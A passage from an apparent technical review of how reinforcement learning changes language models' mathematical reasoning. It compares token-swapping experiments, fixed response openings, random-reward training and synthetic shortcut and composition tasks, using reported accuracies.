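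The AIME problem about integer pairs suggests why. In 16 ordinary samples, Qwen3-4B-Base never gave the correct answer, 117, and its most common answer was 168, which it gave six times. These samples give a method that favours likely responses no basis for preferring 117, whereas a checker would mark that answer correct.

Very predictable text is also not always good. Once a model starts to repeat itself, each further repetition becomes highly probable. Under power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The sampler may have caused some of these failures, since ten rewrites per block may be too few for responses of several thousand tokens.

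These results are evidence against the narrow claim that RL only strengthens responses that were already likely under the base model. RL could still be reweighting the base model's outputs, because rewarding correct answers can also raise the probability of responses that were rare.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues, who measured divergence and found most positions almost unchanged after RL, also tested in *Sparse but Critical* whether the few changed positions account for the gain. In the forward experiment, the base model writes the response, but the RL-tuned model samples the next token wherever the JS divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold. The reverse experiment inserts the base model's tokens into the RL-tuned model's text. They also limited the number of swaps per response, letting the main model finish alone, to measure how accuracy changes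 with more swaps.

The table gives the number of swaps at which Qwen2.5-32B roughly reached the other model's accuracy. It leaves out swaps that happened to produce the same token:

| Exam and RL recipe | Direction | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
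| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
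| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually in both directions. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, but no small group of swaps accounted for the whole difference. DAPO's larger gains took more swaps to reproduce or undo.

The reverse results are harder to interpret than the forward ones. On the 2025 exam, inserting base tokens pushed accuracy below the base model's level, so some of the decline must come from interrupting one model with another, not only from removing what RL had added.

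Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule, which they call RL-Replace. Both models read the same text. Where their most probable next tokens differ, the program takes the RL-tuned model's top token, and everywhere else the base model samples as usual. They tested this hybrid with Qwen3-4B-Base on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
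| Base model, first word fixed as "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
| RL-tuned model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the RL-tuned model. The share of the gain it recovered has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 77% to 109%, but on the MATH subset it recovered at least 86% for all three pairs of models.

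However, a high rate was almost guaranteed. If the base model also used greedy decoding wherever the two models agree, the hybrid would reproduce the RL-tuned model's greedy response word for word. Every token would be the RL-tuned model's top choice, either taken from that model or preferred by both. Sampling at temperature 0.6 makes the match less exact, but the 90.5% is still much less surprising than it looks. The 4% is the informative number, and it mostly reflects how rarely the two models prefer different tokens.

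In the third row of the table, the RL-tuned model only determined where the base model should take its own top token instead of sampling. Together with the fixed opening, this recovered about half of the gain. Some of RL's benefit on these problems therefore comes from less random choices at uncertain points, which the base model could make on its own given a way to identify those points.

### Accuracy without the loss of coverage

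The hybrid did better than both of its parents when given many attempts:

| Pass@256 on 120 AIME problems | Base model | RL-tuned model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

For Qwen3-4B, the hybrid's lead over the RL-tuned model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain, since that interval just includes zero. Picking one model at random to write each whole response, with a 92% chance of picking the RL-tuned model, gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid but a pass@256 of only 61.5%. The benefit therefore depends on combining the models within a response. Each method got the same number of attempts, but the hybrid uses more compute per token because it runs both models.

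A likely reason is that sampling from the base model keeps more variety. In sets of 16 responses, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), the hybrid 9.7 and the RL-tuned model 3.2. RL's better token choices can therefore partly be separated from its loss of variety. When an RL-tuned model's coverage falls to the base model's level in repeated sampling, its token choices may still help with problems that neither model solves alone.

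### Who solves the problem in a mixed response?

One can read the 4% in two ways. Meng and colleagues conclude that RL steers the base model towards solutions it could already reach, rather than introducing entirely new reasoning. The integer-pairs problem fits this reading well. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, while the hybrid succeeded in 10 and the RL-tuned model in 15. In one of the hybrid's successes, the response counts 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. At that point, the base model's top choice was a mark that starts a new section, while the RL-tuned model's was "Wait". The response then checks whether the two families overlap, finds that both contain (0, 0), and subtracts one. The base model wrote most of that check, so it could evidently do it once something prompted it to start.

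But the RL-tuned model chose 84 of the 2,085 tokens in that response, each based on the problem and the work so far. If every choice were between two plausible tokens, 84 choices could pick out one text from about $10^{25}$ possible texts. Knowing when to doubt a result is also a large part of mathematical skill, so a student who checks for double counting only when a teacher says "wait" has not fully learned to solve counting problems.

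Some of the borrowed tokens contain results rather than prompts. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed all 16 times. On average, the RL-tuned model had changed a number in about five places per response. In one geometry problem, the base model's top choice would have set a length to 0, but the RL-tuned model's token set it to 6. Three quarters of all replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody has yet determined which replacements mattered.

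Token swapping is good evidence about which parts of a response account for RL's gain, but it is rather weak evidence about where the ability came from. If the RL-tuned model were replaced with an unrelated, much stronger model, taking that model's preferred token at every disagreement should also raise accuracy a great deal. That wouldn't show that the base model already had the stronger model's skill.

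Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the base model's uncertainty, which positions RL had changed most. Given one changed and one unchanged position, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. But when they applied power sampling only at the positions it flagged, accuracy stayed at the base level. The base model's uncertainty can be used to locate the positions RL changes, but a sampler that uses only the base model's probabilities does not find the right token to put there.

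### Fixing the first two tokens

A fixed opening uses far less outside information. Wang, Dravid and colleagues looked for short openings that make a base model reason better, and used the same one for every problem. For each model and prompt, they collected the 20 openings the base model was most likely to write and sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 training problems. They then picked the opening whose continuations agreed most often on the final answer, so the search didn't use the correct answers.

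For Olmo-3-7B, it selected a full stop with a blank line, which is a single token, followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B it selected "Alright" and a comma. The recovery rates in this table follow from the published accuracies:

| | Base model | With fixed opening | RL-tuned model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH subset | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
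| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH subset | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 2023 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |

This is the strongest evidence in the section that the base model already had the skill, because two tokens that contain no information about the problem can't give it a method it lacked.

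The first word of a response can affect whether Olmo-3-7B reasons before answering. In one school-level problem, the model must find the total number of students in a school where 834 students are two thirds of the total. When its response begins with "Answer", it immediately writes 1002 and stops. When the response begins with "Okay", it works through the problem in 335 tokens and reaches the correct answer, 1251. The low starting accuracy of 42% therefore partly reflects responses in which the model answered without reasoning.

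Longer responses don't fully explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long and still scored below the unaided base model. The reasoning cue also stayed ahead when the researchers cut off every response at the same length, using limits of 1,000 tokens or more. The choice of word matters, since random words after the blank line gave scores between 33% and 47%.

RL makes these openings more common. In a 300-step GRPO run, the probability of Olmo's opening rose from 14% to 65%, and that of Qwen3-14B's rose from 4% to 58%. To find out how much of the gain came from this change, Wang and colleagues had one version of Olmo-3-7B start each response and the other finish it. The start ran up to the first blank line and two tokens beyond it:

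| Who starts | Who finishes | Accuracy on the MATH subset |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-tuned model | 43.7% |
| RL-tuned model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RL-tuned model | RL-tuned model | 75.1% |

For this model and benchmark, nearly all of the gain comes from how the response begins. The RL-tuned model did barely better than the base model when it had to continue from a typical base-model opening, and the base model roughly matched the RL-tuned model without further help when it was given an RL-style opening.

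RL's measured gain also depends on the prompt. An RL-tuned Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training but only 54.3% with a different one. Fixing the opening raised the score to 92.4%, and the base model with the same prompt and opening scored 91.5%. This model had therefore partly learned from RL to start well after one particular prompt. Measuring the gain with that prompt alone would count some of this habit as better reasoning.

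The method does not work on every model. None of the tested openings helped Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom gave a usable answer under the main prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions unprompted, gained only 2 to 3 points.

### Why an ordinary word can trigger reasoning

Replacing "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo's mid-training data showed that such an opening gets its effect from that data. After training on 10 billion tokens of the edited data, responses that began with "Chicken" were right 37.2% of the time on the MATH subset, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. After training on the full 100 billion tokens, they were right 76.9% of the time, as often as those that began with "Okay". The word kept its usual meaning elsewhere, so the model still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird".

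In another edit to the data, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" before short questions with "Okay". When a response then began with "Okay", the model tended to invent a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. Instructions can get their effect in the same way. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

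After the researchers removed "okay" from the mid-training data, the probability that the model would start a response with it after the blank line fell from 15% to about one in two million. But when they supplied the word, the model reasoned as well as before, probably because the association already existed after pretraining. Ordinary sampling would practically never have revealed that this opening still worked, so a search for rare abilities that relies on sampling can miss one that is easy to bring out.

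The effect of "Okay" also depended on its position. At the start of the first or second paragraph, it raised accuracy to about 70%, but in later paragraphs it lowered accuracy below what it was without the word. The word seems to steer the model toward one kind of text, but only before the response has settled into another kind.

Openings also affect whether a base model refuses harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. Without a fixed opening, the model refused 56% of the unsafe requests and gave harmful responses to 27%. With "Okay" after a blank line, it refused 82% and gave harmful responses to 0.2%, and it refused no more of the harmless requests than before. With "Okay" after a space and before a comma, it refused 38% of the unsafe requests and gave harmful responses to 42%.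 Opening with "I'm sorry" made it refuse harmless requests as well. In the Qwen3 base models, "Okay" after a blank line made refusals less common, so the safer behaviour depends on Olmo's training data. Still, a base model's usual responses are a poor guide to how it might behave after RL changes its usual opening.

### Why "Alright" recovered only a third of the gain

Wang and colleagues recovered the whole gain for Qwen3-14B with "Alright" and a comma, while Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% for Qwen3-4B with "Alright". Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

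The benchmark probably matters. Olmo-3-7B recovered 109% of the gain on the MATH subset but 49% on the 2024 AIME, with the same opening and the same RL-tuned model. Competition problems leave more chances for mistakes after a good start. The benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B recovered its full gain on the AIME too.

The model matters as well. Wang and colleagues searched for the best opening for Qwen3-4B and found "To determine", not "Alright". Zhang and colleagues chose "Alright" because their RL-tuned model often began with it. They did not search for alternatives, so a better opening might have recovered more of the gain. The two studies also used different prompts.

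Stronger RL training produces a larger gain to recover, and the RL-tuned models in the two studies were trained differently. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with RL on the MATH training problems, with responses of at most 4,096 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used a harder set of problems and trained for 460 steps. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.1% on the 2024 AIME, not far below the 26.6% that Wang and colleagues' much larger model scored.

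**The output limit** was 8,192 tokens in one study and 31,744 in the other. A low limit puts an opening that leads to longer reasoning at a disadvantage. The limit made little difference for Olmo on the MATH subset, where the fixed opening still reached 76.5% with 7,168 tokens, but AIME solutions are longer. The RL-tuned model's responses in Zhang and colleagues' test averaged 6,504 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit.

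No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The 35% is also uncertain, because the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and adding ", I" to the opening lowered accuracy from 13.2% to 11.6%. There is stronger evidence that later choices matter. Starting from the same word, the hybrid gained another 5.2 points (95% confidence interval: 3.1 to 7.6), more than half of RL's total gain.

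### Forcing the model to write "Wait"

Zhang and colleagues' RL-tuned model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for its base model. If the word itself caused better reasoning, inserting it into the base model's text should help. They tried several rules on the same 120 AIME problems:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| "Wait" forced when a new section starts after a formula | 4.5% | 20.8% |
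| "Re" forced (the start of words such as "Re-examining") | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Both forced | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| "Re" made more likely without forcing it | 8.5% | 24.2% |

Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening was even worse, at 0.26%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL-tuned model uses the word about as often and benefits from it. Some of those responses may have been failing already, since the rule has more chances to apply when a response is confused.

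The rules fail because they interrupt correct and incorrect work alike. In the integer-pairs problem, "Wait" came just after a total that was wrong by one, but a rule that reacts to layout would treat a correct total the same way. Even a well-placed doubt may not lead to a correction. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the hybrid generated text questioning its unjustified assumption that the diagonals lay along the axes, but then kept the assumption and got the wrong answer.

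These results exclude only crude rules for adding "Wait". A learned rule might choose better moments, and researchers have also steered models by changing their internal activations instead of their text. The experiment does show that RL taught the model something about when to write "Wait", or what to do next, in addition to writing it more often.

### Training with meaningless rewards

Another way to remove RL's contribution is to keep the training but make the reward uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH subset rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the gain from random rewards must come from abilities the model already had.

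Random rewards push each response up as often as down, but they can still change a model in a consistent direction. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule keeps a token's probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. For such a token, the rule limits some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so likely tokens become likelier. In Qwen2.5-Math, this reinforced reasoning in the form of program code, which was useful and already appeared in most of the model's responses.

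The effect depends heavily on the model. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models, whose most likely habits were presumably less useful. Wang and colleagues' openings likewise work only where training has linked some common way of responding to good reasoning. The template may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that the wrong template can suppress much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ability. Almost any kind of training might restore it.

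Memorised test problems are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports signs that Qwen2.5 had seen popular benchmarks in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen, correct rewards improved the model consistently and random ones did not. So meaningless rewards can bring out habits the model already has, and perhaps memorised answers, but there is no sign that they can replace real feedback on unfamiliar problems. A study reporting an RL gain for Qwen2.5 on the MATH subset needs a random-reward run for comparison, because much of the gain might appear there too.

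## Experiments in which the training data are known

With an ordinary base model, researchers can rarely tell whether a procedure that appears after RL was already in the pretraining data. To check this, some researchers train small models from scratch on data they have generated or chosen. In some of these experiments, RL produces steps that were not in the training data by shortening or combining steps that were. This happens only when the pretraining data contain the original steps, the tasks are slightly too hard for the base model, training runs long enough, and the reward depends on shortening or combining steps. When the base model can already do the task, RL mostly selects one of its existing ways of answering.

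### RL on familiar problems

*Echo Chamber* pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with collections of worked problems. Each collection had a recognisable format. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as code, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. After RL on GSM8K, mainly with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, a program could use the format to identify which collection each response resembled.

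With every mixture, the model soon wrote nearly all its responses in one format. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections, this happened during the first pass over the RL problems and coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. A stronger KL penalty kept the model writing some responses in another format and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

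RL usually, but not always, settled on the most accurate format. One small model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and RL moved it almost entirely to TinyGSM. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with similar shares and its TinyGSM responses were still more accurate, but RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and accuracy ended up lower. At the optimum of the idealised objective, a more accurate format always gains on a less accurate one for any given question, so this run is another case where real training departs from the theory.

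RL did more than select a format. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on the MATH subset after RL on the easier GSM8K problems. But the collections were largely derived from GSM8K's training problems, so the base models had already been trained extensively on the rewarded task, and RL put little pressure on them to develop anything new.

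### A puzzle with known rules

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) introduces a task that does give the model such a reason. The task uses an artificial grammar of 20 letters. Each letter can be replaced by any of one to three strings, which are two to six letters long. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an *expansion*, and replacing the string with its letter is a *contraction*. No two letters share a string, so it is always clear which letter a string contracts to.

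The researchers pretrained a 12-layer model on random chains of 5 to 50 such steps. Each line of a chain contains the word before the step, the single rule applied and the word after it, so the data contain no shortcuts.

For RL, a program repeatedly expands a single letter into a word, and the model has to contract the word back to that letter. The model gets a reward of 1 if its lines are in the right format, each line continues from the one before, and the last letter is correct. The checker does not test whether the steps obey the grammar, so a false shortcut can also earn the reward.

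Shortcuts are necessary because each response is limited to 256 tokens. Each line includes the whole word twice, so long solutions quickly exceed the limit. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits at level 1 but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and up to four steps too long at level 5. The RL problems were 60% level 1, 20% level 2 and 20% level 3, so levels 4 and 5 appeared only in the test.

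The pretrained model solved few of the 80 test problems, even with many attempts:

| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

Each level has 16 problems, so the 17.5% is 14 problems, 10 of them at level 1. After RL, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

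### One shortcut worked by hand

Three rules are enough to show how the model saved space: *b* can become *dff*, *c* can become *ae*, and *a* can become *bc*. Contracting *dffae* to a single letter takes three lines if each applies one rule:

1. *dffae* → *bae*, because *dff* contracts to *b*.
2. *bae* → *bc*, because *ae* contracts to *c*.
3. *bc* → *a*.

A *macro contraction* merges steps that depend on each other. Here it goes from *bae* straight to *a*, skipping the line that ends in *bc*. A *parallel contraction* merges independent steps. For example, *dffae* → *bc* replaces *dff* and *ae* at once. Either contraction shortens the solution from three lines to two, the reduction that a level 2 problem requires.

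Because the rules are known, a program can classify every line as a single-rule step, a valid shortcut or a false shortcut. Early in RL, successful solutions consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and had overtaken single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. New macros appeared most often around iteration 10,000. By the end, most macros in the model's responses had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model had built up a stock of reusable shortcuts.

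Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL builds procedures out of weak ingredients in the base model. The evidence is strong for this task, because *bae* → *a* never occurs as a step in the pretraining data. The novelty is still modest, since the data do contain chains in which *bae* becomes *bc* and *bc* becomes *a*, and the model only had to learn to leave out a line. The RL sampler also drew from only the five most probable tokens at each position, so every token in a rewarded shortcut was among the model's top five when it was sampled. This is consistent with token-level comparisons of larger models.

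### Learning from failures as well as successes

The researchers compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning* (RFT), which samples responses, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Both methods used the same problems and checker. RFT improved faster at first but soon levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and finished ahead, especially on the hardest levels. The RFT model also tried many shortcuts, but most were false.

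Counting how often a shortcut appears in right and wrong responses explains the difference. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $n$ correct ones. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. If a shortcut appears in $k^+$ correct and $k^-$ wrong responses, its total advantage is

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

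Each group in this experiment had four responses. If two are correct, and a false shortcut appears in one of them and in both wrong responses, the expression in brackets is 1/2 − 1, or −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. RFT never uses the two wrong responses, so it trains the model to repeat the shortcut along with the rest of the correct response.

Imitation may still be able to produce such procedures. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples, a single update points in the same direction under both methods. The gap therefore comes from small groups and repeated updates, so larger groups might narrow it.

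### Seeing the steps in sequence

In another experiment, the researchers varied how often contractions appeared in pretraining by multiplying their weight by a number $\rho$. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the contraction has a 25% chance at $\rho = 1$ and a 57% chance at $\rho = 4$, the usual setting. A higher $\rho$ produces more contractions and longer unbroken runs of them.

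RL never reliably produced shortcuts in models pretrained with a low $\rho$, while a higher $\rho$ made shortcuts appear earlier and more often. Another dataset, designed to separate the effect of the number of contractions from that of their order, had about as many contractions as at $\rho = 2$ but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one at $\rho = 1$. The base model therefore needed training on rules applied one after another, as well as on the individual rules. This fits the view that RL compresses sequences the model already tends to write.

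### Shortcuts in a pretrained model

A grammar with fixed letters can't show whether the model learned a general operation or memorised particular strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B and Boolean circuits, which are lists of *gates* that compute true or false from their inputs. One gate, "exclusive or" ($\oplus$), gives true only when its two inputs differ, so $B \oplus B$ is always false and $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$ simplifies to $A$. This simplification takes two lines when removing one gate at a time, or one line with a shortcut.

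Qwen3-4B's pretraining data may have included such simplifications, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate does and how to remove gates one at a time. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within 128 tokens, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four levels beyond the limit. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid shortcut and no invalid steps.

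The shortcuts also worked with new variables. In this table, $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not":

| Shortcut | Required during RL | Circuits where the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

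The fine-tuning examples had included none of the four. The third resembles the first two because part of the expression always has the same value and drops out. The fourth, absorption, relies on a different idea, so the model generalised narrowly.

Renaming the gates doesn't fully rule out recall, since a model that has learned what a token does could connect it with a gate it knows. But absorption is a standard identity, so if RL had only restored access to textbook Boolean algebra, the model would probably have used absorption at least once in 11 circuits.

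### A reason to combine skills

A model can also learn to combine skills it has practised only separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that transform text, with uninformative names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the text, so applying both in that order turns "tiheass" into "saehit".

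The model first learned the functions one at a time from its own correct responses. It had written these with the definitions in the prompt, and the researchers removed the definitions before fine-tuning. During RL, the model saw only the function names and got a reward for the correct final text. The test used combinations of functions that had not appeared in the RL problems. The level of a problem is the number of functions it combines:

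| Training after the first stage | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions brought accuracy at level 1 to about 90% but barely helped with combinations. When training also included pairs, accuracy at level 4 rose from 1% to about 15%, although no training problem combined more than two functions. At level 5, the lead of a model trained on single functions and pairs grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. At levels 1 and 2, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it does in most tests of mathematics.

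The errors also changed. On level 3 problems, more than half of the starting model's responses ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. After RL on pairs, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures were mistakes within single functions. RL on combined text functions also helped with Countdown, the number game. A model that had learned basic Countdown through imitation solved 17% of problems with three numbers before this training and 35% after it. A model without the basic Countdown training failed completely.

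Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model a new skill of combining functions. But Llama may already have had this skill, because its undisclosed pretraining data almost certainly included program code with nested functions. The first stage then trained the model on about 116,000 responses that each involved a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs of functions could have restored an ability that the first stage suppressed. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that combination learned in this experiment is hard to separate from the amplification of patterns already present in pretraining.

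Other experiments support the idea that models learn to combine skills only when the reward depends on combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, but the models seldom solved problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

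But a reward for combining may not be enough either. The models in *Select and Improve* (2026) worked on chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. If supervised fine-tuning included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in fine-tuning, RL on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each part. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found something similar with models that wrote small programs. Fine-tuning taught the models to combine operations, provided the examples had no simpler solution, and RL preserved this ability without extending it to deeper combinations.

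These results conflict less if Llama could already nest functions before Yuan and colleagues began training it. The same reasoning may explain why training only on single operations improved multi-step performance in the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues described under the theory of composition. Their models may already have been able to chain operations and failed mainly because they performed the individual steps unreliably. RL on single steps should help in that case, but not when the model can't connect the steps.

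### Problems just out of reach

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* varied the difficulty of the RL problems while keeping the pretraining data fixed. The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A response counted as correct only if its final answer and every intermediate step were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

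On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, did raise pass@128, by up to 42%. The gains appeared both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. RL was less effective when the training problems were much easier or much harder than those with 11 to 14 operations. The researchers recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but can solve in several attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

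This could explain the dispute over repeated sampling. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks resemble material that appears many times in base models' training data, so reinforcement learning may have little coverage left to add, whereas artificial tasks leave more room for gains.

A model can solve longer problems without a new idea, however, because improvements in single steps compound over a long solution. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse the ability to combine skills in new ways with the ability to handle longer problems. The interplay study did find that correct solutions to long problems more often had structures unlike the familiar ones. But a solution had to match its problem's structure to count as correct, so this finding may largely reflect which problems the models could solve.

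A second experiment tested how much pretraining data in a given setting RL needs to transfer a skill to that setting. The generator could present the same calculation in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, one setting appeared in problems with up to 20 operations and another only in two-operation problems. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million tokens, far more than a few examples.

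The best split of compute between mid-training and RL also depended on the difficulty of the problems. With mid-training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, spending 20% of the remaining compute on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. Spending 80% on RL worked better for problems of 15 to 20 operations. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers added 4 to 5% to pass@1 on these longest problems.

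### Sudden improvement after a long delay

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to get GRPO started on problems that the model never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a text language for the factories, so no finished solution could have been in the pretraining data.

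In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a certain pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only factories that passed every test, made no progress. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, and almost none of its factories passed every test.

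The model learned the task when the researchers warmed it up with partial credit and then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of responses passed all the tests. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Someone who had stopped at step 400 would have concluded that RL couldn't teach this model the task. The researchers call the abrupt rise *grokking*, which means sudden generalisation after a long period of training with little visible progress.

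The 450 flat steps may have included some correct solutions. Each step used 16 responses to each of 48 puzzles, or 768 responses, for a total of about 346,000. A solution that appeared once in 10,000 responses would have turned up about 35 times, often enough for GRPO to begin reinforcing it. The abrupt rise is therefore compatible with the model gradually building on rare successes.

Even with partial credit, the model never passed all the tests on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if the easier puzzles required a similar idea. Training on another pattern-matching family led to near mastery, while training on an equally difficult family that involved reading colours as binary numbers did not.

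Whether the model learned a new way of reasoning is less certain. The language was new, but recognising a pattern by moving between a fixed set of states is a standard exercise in computer science. RL may have taught the model to express a familiar method with unfamiliar commands. That would still be more than making an existing solution more frequent, since the model had to work out how to apply the method to the game.

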